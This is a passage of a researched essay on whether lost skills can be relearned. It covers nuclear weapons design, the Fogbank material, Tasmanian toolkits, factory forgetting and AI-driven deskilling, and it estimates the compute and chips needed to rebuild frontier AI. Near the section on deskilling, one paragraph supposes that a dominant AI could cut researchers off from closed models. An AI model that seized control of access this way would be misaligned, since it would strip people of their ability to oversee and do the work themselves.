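MacKenzie and Spinardi give several reasons for caution about their own evidence, and the first weakens the table most. Every programme except Livermore's had to produce its fissile material as well as design a weapon, and production usually took far more people and money. Nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The time also depends on how urgently a government wants the weapon and what resources it provides. They therefore refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". The nine years China took mostly reflect the time needed to build an industry, so they are a poor measure of lost skill.

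Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to make that step, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three. Only France, which took eight, was slower than the United States.

Another limit is that people are very unlikely to forget that the weapons are possible, however long a halt lasts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, told Congress in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the thing had gone off. Burr (2003) quotes this in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* and points out that every government since has known it. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the effect. During the war, French, German and Soviet physicists were mostly less confident than the Americans and British that a bomb was practicable, and the German and Soviet governments were not convinced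 until 1945. That year the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into an all-out effort. The British test of 1952 then persuaded people in France that the bomb wasn't only for superpowers, and the Chinese test of 1964 had a similar effect on developing countries.

Useful skills also survive in other industries. Nuclear power companies train people to handle the same materials and do some of the same calculations, and a few military and civilian specialists do work related to the rest of the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote South African officials who said that cooperation on nuclear power had improved the competence of their engineers, though it hadn't directly helped the weapons programme. These people would keep practising if only weapons work stopped, so the skills would disappear completely only if the other industries also lost them or stopped using them.

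Lastly, all the well-documented programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary, because their governments wanted the first bomb to lead to a modern arsenal. A group that wanted only one crude weapon might need much less skill. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued this forcefully in the 1970s, but Teller called it a myth. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment that written descriptions would not be enough without someone experienced in the techniques. No group is known to have tried to build a crude weapon this way, so MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the possibility open.

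### Three young physicists and the open literature

Livermore had already run an experiment that bears on this last point. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. People called it the Nth Country Experiment because of a worry at the time that a fifth country would get the bomb after the fourth, and so on up to some unknown number *n*.

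The National Security Archive (2025), an American organisation that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the Nth Country Experiment. The goal was a "credible" design for a weapon that, built in small numbers, would give a small country some influence abroad. The physicists could use Livermore's computers but no classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track.

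Livermore expected the experiment to last a year. It lasted three, with the physicists working part-time, and used three person-years in total. They finished their draft report in December 1966, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then presented their work to government agencies without knowing whether the design was any good. After the last briefing, James Frank, the weapons designer who had edited the report on the experiment, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same size as the Hiroshima explosion.

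Three person-years is very little work compared with that of the 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos. Two reviewers suggested that the physicists had made the task harder than it had to be. They had picked the more difficult of two known approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and a government in a hurry might have chosen the easier one. However, Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, and Frank put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

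Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody built anything. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and several hundred people to run them. Livermore's report put the cost of producing the plutonium at around $60 million for the plant, at the prices of the time, and about $10 million a year after that. The hardest work in the Soviet and British programmes was making the parts, which the experiment left out entirely. According to journalists' accounts that the archive summarises, the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop tried to build it.

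The physicists also had help that a real country would lack. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers they never met calculated the result and sent it back. Khariton's team had to do its own experiments, even though it had a stolen description of the bomb. At the end, Frank, who had decades of practice, judged whether the physicists' design would work. A country without such a person could find out only by testing its design.

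Even so, the experiment weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that tacit knowledge is important in design as well as in manufacture. The interviews support that claim for advanced warheads, but three talented beginners with a good library got most of the way to a simple design on paper. The evidence fits together better if the scarce skill lies mainly in manufacture and in the judgement needed for advanced designs, while a simple design is close to explicit knowledge.

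Frank seems to have held a similar view. According to the National Security Archive, he argued in the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

### Friction

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a moving object without necessarily stopping it. They argue that after a long enough halt, even people with full records of the old programme would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal, especially if they also had to produce the fissile material. Slower work would also give others more chance to notice it.

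Suppose that other governments have a chance *p* of discovering a secret programme in any one year. If the programme needs *t* years, the chance that they discover it before it finishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

If a weapons programme has a 30% chance of being caught each year, the chance that it is caught before it finishes is 30% for a one-year programme, 76% for a four-year programme and 94% for an eight-year programme. The 30% figure is invented, but longer programmes are more likely to be caught, so a delay can matter a great deal even if it would never stop a determined government.

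MacKenzie and Spinardi give some evidence that governments do notice nuclear programmes. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their 1995 article for *The Independent*, they write that American intelligence was able to follow even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. American agencies did worse with Iraq, underestimating how serious its programme was in the late 1980s despite plenty of evidence that it existed. MacKenzie and Spinardi also call the politics of acting on such warnings "quite another matter".

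The difficulty of relearning weapons design would not by itself keep nuclear weapons from returning. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that deliberate uninvention would have to combine letting the skill lapse, controlling fissile material, and changing what governments want, so that they see no advantage in starting again. Most policy has concentrated on fissile material, perhaps because it can be locked up and counted.

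### What happens when the work stops

The United States has suspended nuclear testing twice, first briefly and then for decades. The first suspension, which was voluntary, lasted from 1958 to 1961. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people trusted their calculations more as the pause went on, particularly after some senior staff had left. When tests resumed, one of them showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how warheads change with age, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal. The designers were as intelligent as before and still had their documents, but for three years they had no tests to regularly show them their mistakes.

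The longer pause in testing began in 1992. At a meeting in 1993, 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos discussed how it would affect them. One worried that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, and suggested that if the laboratories couldn't test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons altogether. Nobody disagreed on the record. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term "accidental uninvention" for the possibility that governments might keep their weapons but lose much of the skill behind them.

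In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, describes a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Someone has to maintain all of these and the connections between them, or the system breaks down, a process he calls "unmaking". He borrows a distinction from research on declining technologies. In weak decline, people stop using a technology, but its parts remain and they can easily start again. In strong decline, the materials and the people who knew how to use them are gone.

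In the 1990s the American nuclear weapons programme showed signs of mild decline. Senior officials lost interest after the Soviet Union collapsed, nuclear careers in the armed forces became less attractive, and the laboratories had trouble recruiting. The plant that made plutonium parts closed over safety and environmental problems, and officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Congress was alarmed and commissioned a series of studies. The government then spent enormous sums on computers and experimental facilities to provide the knowledge that nuclear tests once had. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe this spending as repair, meaning a great deal of effort to keep a set of warheads much as they were.

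Nuclear testing is the clearest case, because the US government set a deadline for resuming it. A 1993 presidential directive required the laboratories to be ready to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months of an order. They ran exercises at the test site, reported on their readiness and kept a list of retired staff who could come back. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted a retired Los Alamos manager who thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

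That judgement comes from a country with a large budget, working laboratories and thousands of warheads, less than thirty years after its last test. The Department of Energy was more confident in its written plans. In 2017 it planned on six to ten months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and 60 months for one that would develop something new. Skill had faded most in the most elaborate work, and the ability to run a simple test could still be recovered soonest.

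Geoffrey Steeves, a US Air Force officer whom Ritchie cites, counts 15 specialties in a single underground test. Outside industry can keep some of them alive, which makes complete loss less likely, but a test needs all of them together. If each had a 90% chance of surviving a long halt, the chance that all 15 survived would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. A document, by contrast, survives if any one of its copies does. The same figures imply that usually only one or two specialties would be missing, and people relearning those could get help from specialists in the others. The rebuild time would depend mostly on whichever missing specialty took longest to relearn.

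Ritchie doubts that disarmed governments could keep a programme ready to restart for long, as Schelling's hair-trigger plans would require. It would need money, recruits and political attention every year, for weapons they had agreed to give up. The Americans couldn't keep one activity ready even though they wanted to. Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, raises a similar doubt about Schell's hope that the ability to rebuild would deter. He accepts that nobody may be able to erase the knowledge from the world, but thinks a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what it once knew how to do.

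Ritchie doesn't claim that disarmament could be guaranteed to last. He expects that a state determined to get the weapons back, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, would probably succeed. He adds that a country with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines would have a head start.

If weapons design skills faded, a government that had hidden a few finished bombs would keep its monopoly longer, because its rivals would take longer to rebuild. But its bombs would also be ageing. A senior figure at Los Alamos once imagined a team noticing, twenty years on, that a stored weapon looked different. The team would call the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would still work, and he wondered whether they could rely on the answer. A government with a secret stock would have to put the same question to a much smaller group of people.

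## When technologies are lost, and whether machine learning could be

MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that the ability to design nuclear weapons would fade if everyone stopped designing them for long enough. No nuclear power has stopped for that long. But people have lost other techniques, and those cases suggest what makes a skill easy to lose and how long it takes to recover.

### Relearning a warhead material

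In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, set out to refurbish a submarine warhead called the W76. The warhead contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when it finished the last W76s. The government then closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot line.

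GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, explains why making Fogbank again was hard. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left. It anticipated the problem, so it allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, which it hoped to open in March 2005, and planned to practise on the pilot line in the meantime. It also considered a substitute that was easier to make, but rejected it in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

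The NNSA then temporarily moved the pilot line's money to other warheads. The new plant opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules. In March 2007 the engineers found that their final batches were faulty. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead was still finished a year behind schedule, in September 2008. GAO puts the cost of these problems at $69 million, including $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

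The original makers had never fully understood why their process worked. Their way of purifying an ingredient left behind some of an impurity that a later step relied on. Nobody knew this, so nobody had recorded it or tried to control it. The new plant's purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once investigators had worked this out, the engineers added the right amount back as a separate step. Complete records from the 1980s wouldn't have explained the problem, and neither could the retired staff. Similarly, the builders of one laser in Collins's study hadn't realized that it worked because of its transformer.

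People disagree about whether the Fogbank case counts as lost knowledge. In answers reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, the NNSA denies that it ever forgot the recipe. It blames the normal difficulties of starting a new plant, which the retirements made worse. The Center reads the audit as evidence of bad management, not missing expertise. The audit supports both readings, since it describes lost knowledge as a known risk that the NNSA then handled badly.

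The dates suggest that the original estimate was about right. The NNSA says it has made usable Fogbank since spring 2008, roughly two years after the new plant opened and nearly twenty years after the old one finished its last batch. The agency had a pilot line, old warheads for comparison, and some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, but two years is still a short time to rebuild a process with few records and almost no experienced staff.

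In the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the journalist Jonathan Last compares Fogbank to the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and doubts that the American government could still build a Saturn V. He may be right, but NASA designed a different large rocket instead, which sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in 2022. The NNSA likewise developed a substitute material for Fogbank. People who had to restart AI development wouldn't need to reproduce any particular model either. They could use any method that produced a capable enough one.

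### Tasmania and the number of learners

Fogbank was one product of one plant. The best-known claim that a whole society lost skills concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those plus hundreds more. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians once had a larger toolkit. Bone tools become rarer in the archaeological record from about 8,000 years ago and then vanish. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago.

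Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, explains this with a model of how people learn from each other. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α. But learners make different mistakes, with a spread of β, so a few get lucky and end up better than the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of those. If N people are learning from each other, average skill changes in each generation by

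Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what copying loses, and the second is what the group gains by having many attempts to choose from. Skill grows only if N is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to learn from others. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620 learners to survive, one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners for any given skill, based on a population of about 4,000. He assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and he leaves out children and older people. In the model, the Tasmanians would have kept skills with a ratio of 7 and slowly lost those with a ratio of 8. This fits the archaeological record as Henrich reads it, since Tasmanian stone tools, which he treats as simpler, improved slightly while bone tools declined.

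The model has attracted strong criticism. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. People may drop a skill when they start getting their food in another way, which he thinks is a likelier explanation than a shortage of experts to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that the Tasmanians lost difficult skills. Bone points are the only tools we know they stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. If a fall in the number of learners had caused difficult skills to disappear first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making baskets before bone points.

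Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person, since children in many small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had already considered this, and showed that the threshold stays the same if people copy their parents some of the time. But when people copy only their parents, the simulations by Vaesen and colleagues show no link between population size and skill. Henrich's model also leaves out that people can make up for a lack of gifted teachers by practising more.

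Direct tests of the link between population size and technology have given mixed results. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other factor, such as the risk of food shortages, only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had groups of different sizes make paper planes over several "generations" of participants, and the smaller groups' planes improved most. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that other models make similar predictions without the disputed assumptions, and that their critics ignored these models.

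It's hard to say what happened in Tasmania, but the model is still useful for thinking about machine learning. It applies to skills that people learn by imitation, where every copy loses something. A computer copies a program exactly, which makes α zero, so written knowledge needs no minimum number of learners. For unwritten skill, the formula gives the highest ratio of α to β, and so the hardest skill, that a given number of people could sustain. The limit is about 9.1 for the few thousand people who have helped to train frontier models (say 5,000), and about 13.3 for 340,000 publishing researchers. Henrich gives no measured values of α and β for any real skill, so these figures mean little on their own. But because the formula uses the logarithm of N, a tenfold cut in the number of learners lowers the limit by only 2.3.

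The Tasmanian losses, if they happened, also took thousands of years. Technologies seem to be lost slowly when there are too few people to learn them from.

### How fast factories forget

Economists have measured faster losses of know-how in factories. A factory usually needs fewer hours of work per ship or plane as it builds more. Researchers can therefore treat the number already built as a stock of experience and estimate how much of the old experience still helps.

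Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated that the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, lost about 25% of their experience every month. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would have only about 3% of its experience left. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same yards and found a much lower rate, roughly 4% to 6% a month.

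In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a large passenger jet. The hours needed per plane fell as Lockheed gained experience, but rose again when it cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that about 39% of the company's experience disappeared each year.

If a factory loses a share *d* of its experience each year and builds nothing for *t* years, it keeps (1 − d)ᵗ of that experience. With Benkard's figure, that is 0.61⁵, or about 8%, after five years, and 0.61²⁰, or about 0.005%, after twenty. Lockheed built 250 TriStars in all. If it had stopped then, it would have had about 21 planes' worth of experience left after five years and about a hundredth of a plane's worth after twenty. The table compares this with the other estimates, using 5% a month for Thompson, and with an invented case in which a factory loses experience slowly.

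| Estimate | Loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 25% a month | 3% | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 5% a month | 54% | 5% | Practically nothing |
| Benkard, TriStar | 39% a year | 61% | 8% | 0.005% |
| Invented slow case | 10% a year | 90% | 59% | 12% |

These losses of experience increase the labour per plane by less than you might expect from the percentages, because experience has diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the hours per plane by 20%, a typical figure in manufacturing. A factory that drops from 100% of its experience to 8% has halved its experience about three and a half times, so each plane takes about 2.2 times as many hours as before. Even a factory with no experience left would still have its drawings and tools,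 which Lockheed's engineers had to create the first time.

The long-run figures are also extrapolations, because the shipyards and Lockheed were still producing when the researchers measured them. Nobody knows whether loss continues at the same rate through twenty years of idleness. Some of what the estimates count as forgetting is probably workers leaving or moving to unfamiliar jobs during cutbacks, which could be quickly reversed if the same workers came back.

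### Losing people and losing buildings

Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used two disasters in German universities to study whether a field depends more on its people or on its equipment. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and some departments lost far more people than others. During the war, Allied bombing destroyed some departments' buildings and left others standing.

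According to the published version, Waldinger (2016), losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second to about the 48th. Losing leading scientists did by far the most damage, because they attract other good scientists.

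This is good evidence that people hold a field's knowledge, but there are two reasons to be careful about applying it to AI. The first is that many of the dismissed scientists kept working in other countries, so the world retained most of the knowledge that the German departments lost. The effect would be similar if AI researchers left one company or country. For the world to lose what they know, something would have to stop them from working anywhere.

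The second is that equipment mattered less then. In a summary on the LSE Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger warns that science now depends much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so losing 10% of its chips would probably hurt a company more than losing some rooms hurt a 1930s chemistry department. But the company could replace the chips, as the universities replaced their buildings, provided somebody was still making them.

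Scientists can also lose touch with a field without losing their jobs. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the effects of the First World War and a later boycott, which cut scientists in the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies) off from colleagues abroad. Scientists cited recent foreign work less often and produced less basic science. They still had their skills and libraries but had lost access to new discoveries abroad, which suggests that breaking up a research community does some damage even if its members are unharmed.

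### What makes a skill easy to lose

In these cases, skills were easiest to lose when few people had them, nobody practised them, no other industry needed them, testing them was expensive and the records were poor. Fogbank met nearly all of these conditions. One plant made it for one customer, and when the plant closed, nobody else had a reason to make it.

Weapons design meets most of the conditions, while machine learning as a whole meets hardly any. The table lists the skill of training frontier models separately because the answers for it are different.

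| Condition for loss | Weapons design | Ordinary machine learning | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have the skill | About 50 to 70 good American designers in the late 1980s | Hundreds of thousands | A few thousand |
| Nobody practises it | No American nuclear test since 1992 | Constant practice | Practice depends on a few companies |
| No civilian use | Only in related work, such as nuclear power | In most industries | The same models are sold to the public |
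| Tests are expensive | Years of preparation and a national test site | Minutes or hours on one computer | Weeks or months on thousands of chips |
| Records are poor | Secret, and incomplete even for insiders | Papers, textbooks and public code | Mostly secret |

Civilian use keeps people practising a skill even when nobody intends to preserve it. If governments banned the training of frontier models, people would still train models to forecast the weather, filter spam and translate documents, so they would still clean data, adjust learning rates and track down bugs. Engineers in nuclear power stations keep some weapons-related skills alive in a similar way, but the overlap is greater in AI because a small language model uses largely the same methods as a big one.

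The most important difference between nuclear weapons and machine learning may be how quickly and cheaply ideas can be tested. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Karpathy's small chatbot takes about two hours to train, so one rented machine could do 1,054 training runs in 88 days, for about $51,000. Smaller models train in minutes on a laptop. In a morning, a student can test two theories about why a small model isn't learning, while a weapons designer with two theories that both fit the old tests may never find out which is right.

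Easy testing also makes teachers less necessary. When a TEA laser failed, its builders often couldn't tell which of many details was wrong without an expert's help. Someone training a small model can change one detail at a time and check whether the error on unseen text falls. This takes patience, but it lets people regain a good deal of unwritten skill on their own.

A training program is also a more complete record than a written recipe. A recipe contains only what its author thought was important, which is why nobody had recorded the impurity in Fogbank. A training program contains every step the computer carries out, including any that matter for reasons nobody has noticed. If a model trains well only because of a bug, anyone who copies the file copies the bug too. The record still isn't complete, because the program depends on outside software, data and hardware, and a new version of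 any of them can remove the lucky accident, just as better purification did at Oak Ridge.

Weapons laboratories now put a lot of effort into their records. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine how it preserves what its staff know, passes it on to new recruits and keeps it secret. Secrecy makes knowledge harder to preserve and pass on, and the leading AI companies have the same problem because they keep secrets for commercial reasons.

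Frontier training looks more like weapons design than the rest of machine learning does. If the leading companies closed and their staff scattered, some of the knowledge would probably fade at roughly the rates economists found in factories. But people could recover much of it by working up from smaller models, since each step is a cheaper version of the next. Nuclear weapons designers could not relearn their work this way, because they have no small, cheap nuclear explosions to practise on.

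All of this assumes that people still have computers. Without them, people could no longer easily test machine learning methods, and machine learning would start to resemble any other skill that nobody can practise.

### Skills that fade while the work goes on

People can lose skills when a machine takes over the work, not only when the work stops, as assumed so far. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its models also lead a growing share of its research. The field could keep advancing while fewer and fewer people know how to do the work themselves.

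There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies, and they still did some without the system. When working without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed, such as the doctors' workload. But a drop of about a fifth in a few months is large for doctors with this much experience.

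Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Those who trusted the AI more said they thought less critically about its work. The findings are self-reported, and trusting a reliable tool may be sensible.

In a study closer to machine learning, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. Those who used the assistant mostly to ask for explanations did much better than those who had it write the code for them.

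Debugging is a large part of what people learn by training models, so this result is a bad sign for the next generation of researchers. But it comes from a single short session, so it can't show whether programmers who use AI for years end up knowing less or learn other things instead.

The effect on newcomers may matter more than the effect on experts. Suppose careers last 40 years and, from now on, no new researcher learns to train a model without AI. After 5 years, seven eighths of researchers would still have learned without AI, and after 20 years, half would have. Their skills would get rusty over time, but the field would not quickly lose the people who could teach others.

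Handing the work to AI also moves the skill from people into the models, which is called black-boxing. Whether this makes the skill easier or harder to lose depends on who controls the models. Downloaded open-weight models would preserve it, but the owner of a closed model can cut researchers off in a day. A dominant AI would probably control the closed models or be one of them. If it cut off access, people who had stopped doing the work themselves would have to do it without an assistant, after forgetting some of the skill.

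If people stopped building AI, they could relearn the basics quickly, but getting back to the frontier would take much longer. Disuse would probably add years to rebuilding, but it wouldn't make people unable to build AI.

Disuse is also preventable. Airline pilots have had this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. AI companies could ask their researchers to do some training runs without AI, but that would slow the work down, and a company a few months ahead of its competitors has little reason to do it.

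## What else building AI requires, and how long rebuilding takes

The argument about rivals assumes that people who still know how to build AI can regain everything else they need. They probably could, but how long it would take depends mostly on what happens to the chips.

### How much computing a large model needs

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ training operations a second. A large run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. So the length of a run is

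seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ operations. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 Google chips, each capable of at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together, the chips could have done 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in that time at full speed, or about 10²¹ at 40% of full speed. One H100 could do 10²¹ operations in 29 days.

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4. That is 500,000 times as many as GPT-2 used, and a single H100 chip would need about 40,000 years to perform them. Newer models have probably used more, since the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. But companies rarely publish the figures.

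| Training run | Operations | One H100 | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 10²¹ | 29 days | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 320 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years | 40 years | 5 months |

These times are underestimates for large numbers of chips, because it is harder to use them all fully and failures are more frequent. Someone who knew everything about AI and owned one chip could build a model as good as the best of 2019, but not one as good as the best of 2025.

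The electricity is easier to find than the chips. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a training run the size of Grok 4's uses about 490 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 47,000 American homes use in a year. Many countries could spare that much. Delivering it to one place is harder, and Epoch AI estimates that companies need about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt.

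### A company that keeps its engineers but loses chips

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a partial test of what happens when skilled people lose access to chips. Moonshot said its open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at its release, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Chinese companies can't freely import the best Nvidia chips, so some rented them in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing.

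Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but that could grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would still have its engineers, its code and any chips it has in China.

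This is a forecast from unnamed sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made their models harder to distil. Partly because of those safeguards, another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source expects the chip rule to delay it further, to early 2027 or later. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation can undercut limits on chips, because a developer who learns from someone else's model needs less computing.

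Better methods can also make up for some missing chips. While its larger model was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs like models with two to three trillion.

China can also make some of its own chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think the new limits will hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has a capacity equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. That is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, but if Huawei could use the whole site for one training run, it could match Grok 4's training computation in four and a half months.

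### Why chipmaking is hard to relearn

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that sits beside the processor. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits.

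Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the main hardware companies, compared with about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. They think only a few thousand of the hardware employees may be crucial. More importantly, each of them knows a small part of the work. Five engineers at Meta could train a large language model on chips made by others, but a team that small could not make the chips.

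A chip factory also has to learn how to run its own process. It builds each chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer, in hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust or a slightly wrong temperature can ruin part of the wafer. The share of chips that work is the yield. In the simplest model, which assumes that defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor covers about 1 cm² and a large AI chip about 8 cm², so defects do far more harm to AI chips. The last column shows how many wafers a factory would need for 145,000 chips, enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days, if about 60 large chips fit on a wafer.

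| Defects per cm² | Phone chips that work | AI chips that work | Wafers for 145,000 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | 7.2 million |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.8% | 132,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 5,400 |

Real designs do better than this at high defect rates because engineers add spare sections and switch off the faulty ones. Even so, a new factory with a poor yield could make phone chips but hardly any AI chips, while a mature factory could make 145,000 AI chips from a small part of its yearly output.

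Engineers improve the yield by finding what causes each kind of defect and changing the process, which is known as yield learning. An advanced wafer takes around three months to pass through all the steps, so engineers see the full result of a change only about four times a year, though they can test single steps more quickly and run many wafers at once. Someone training a small chatbot can see the full result of a change in two hours.

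A written recipe also helps less in chipmaking than in machine learning. Intel long had a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory duplicated a working one down to details that nobody had shown to matter. Written instructions were not enough for the builders of the TEA laser either.

### China's attempt to copy an EUV machine

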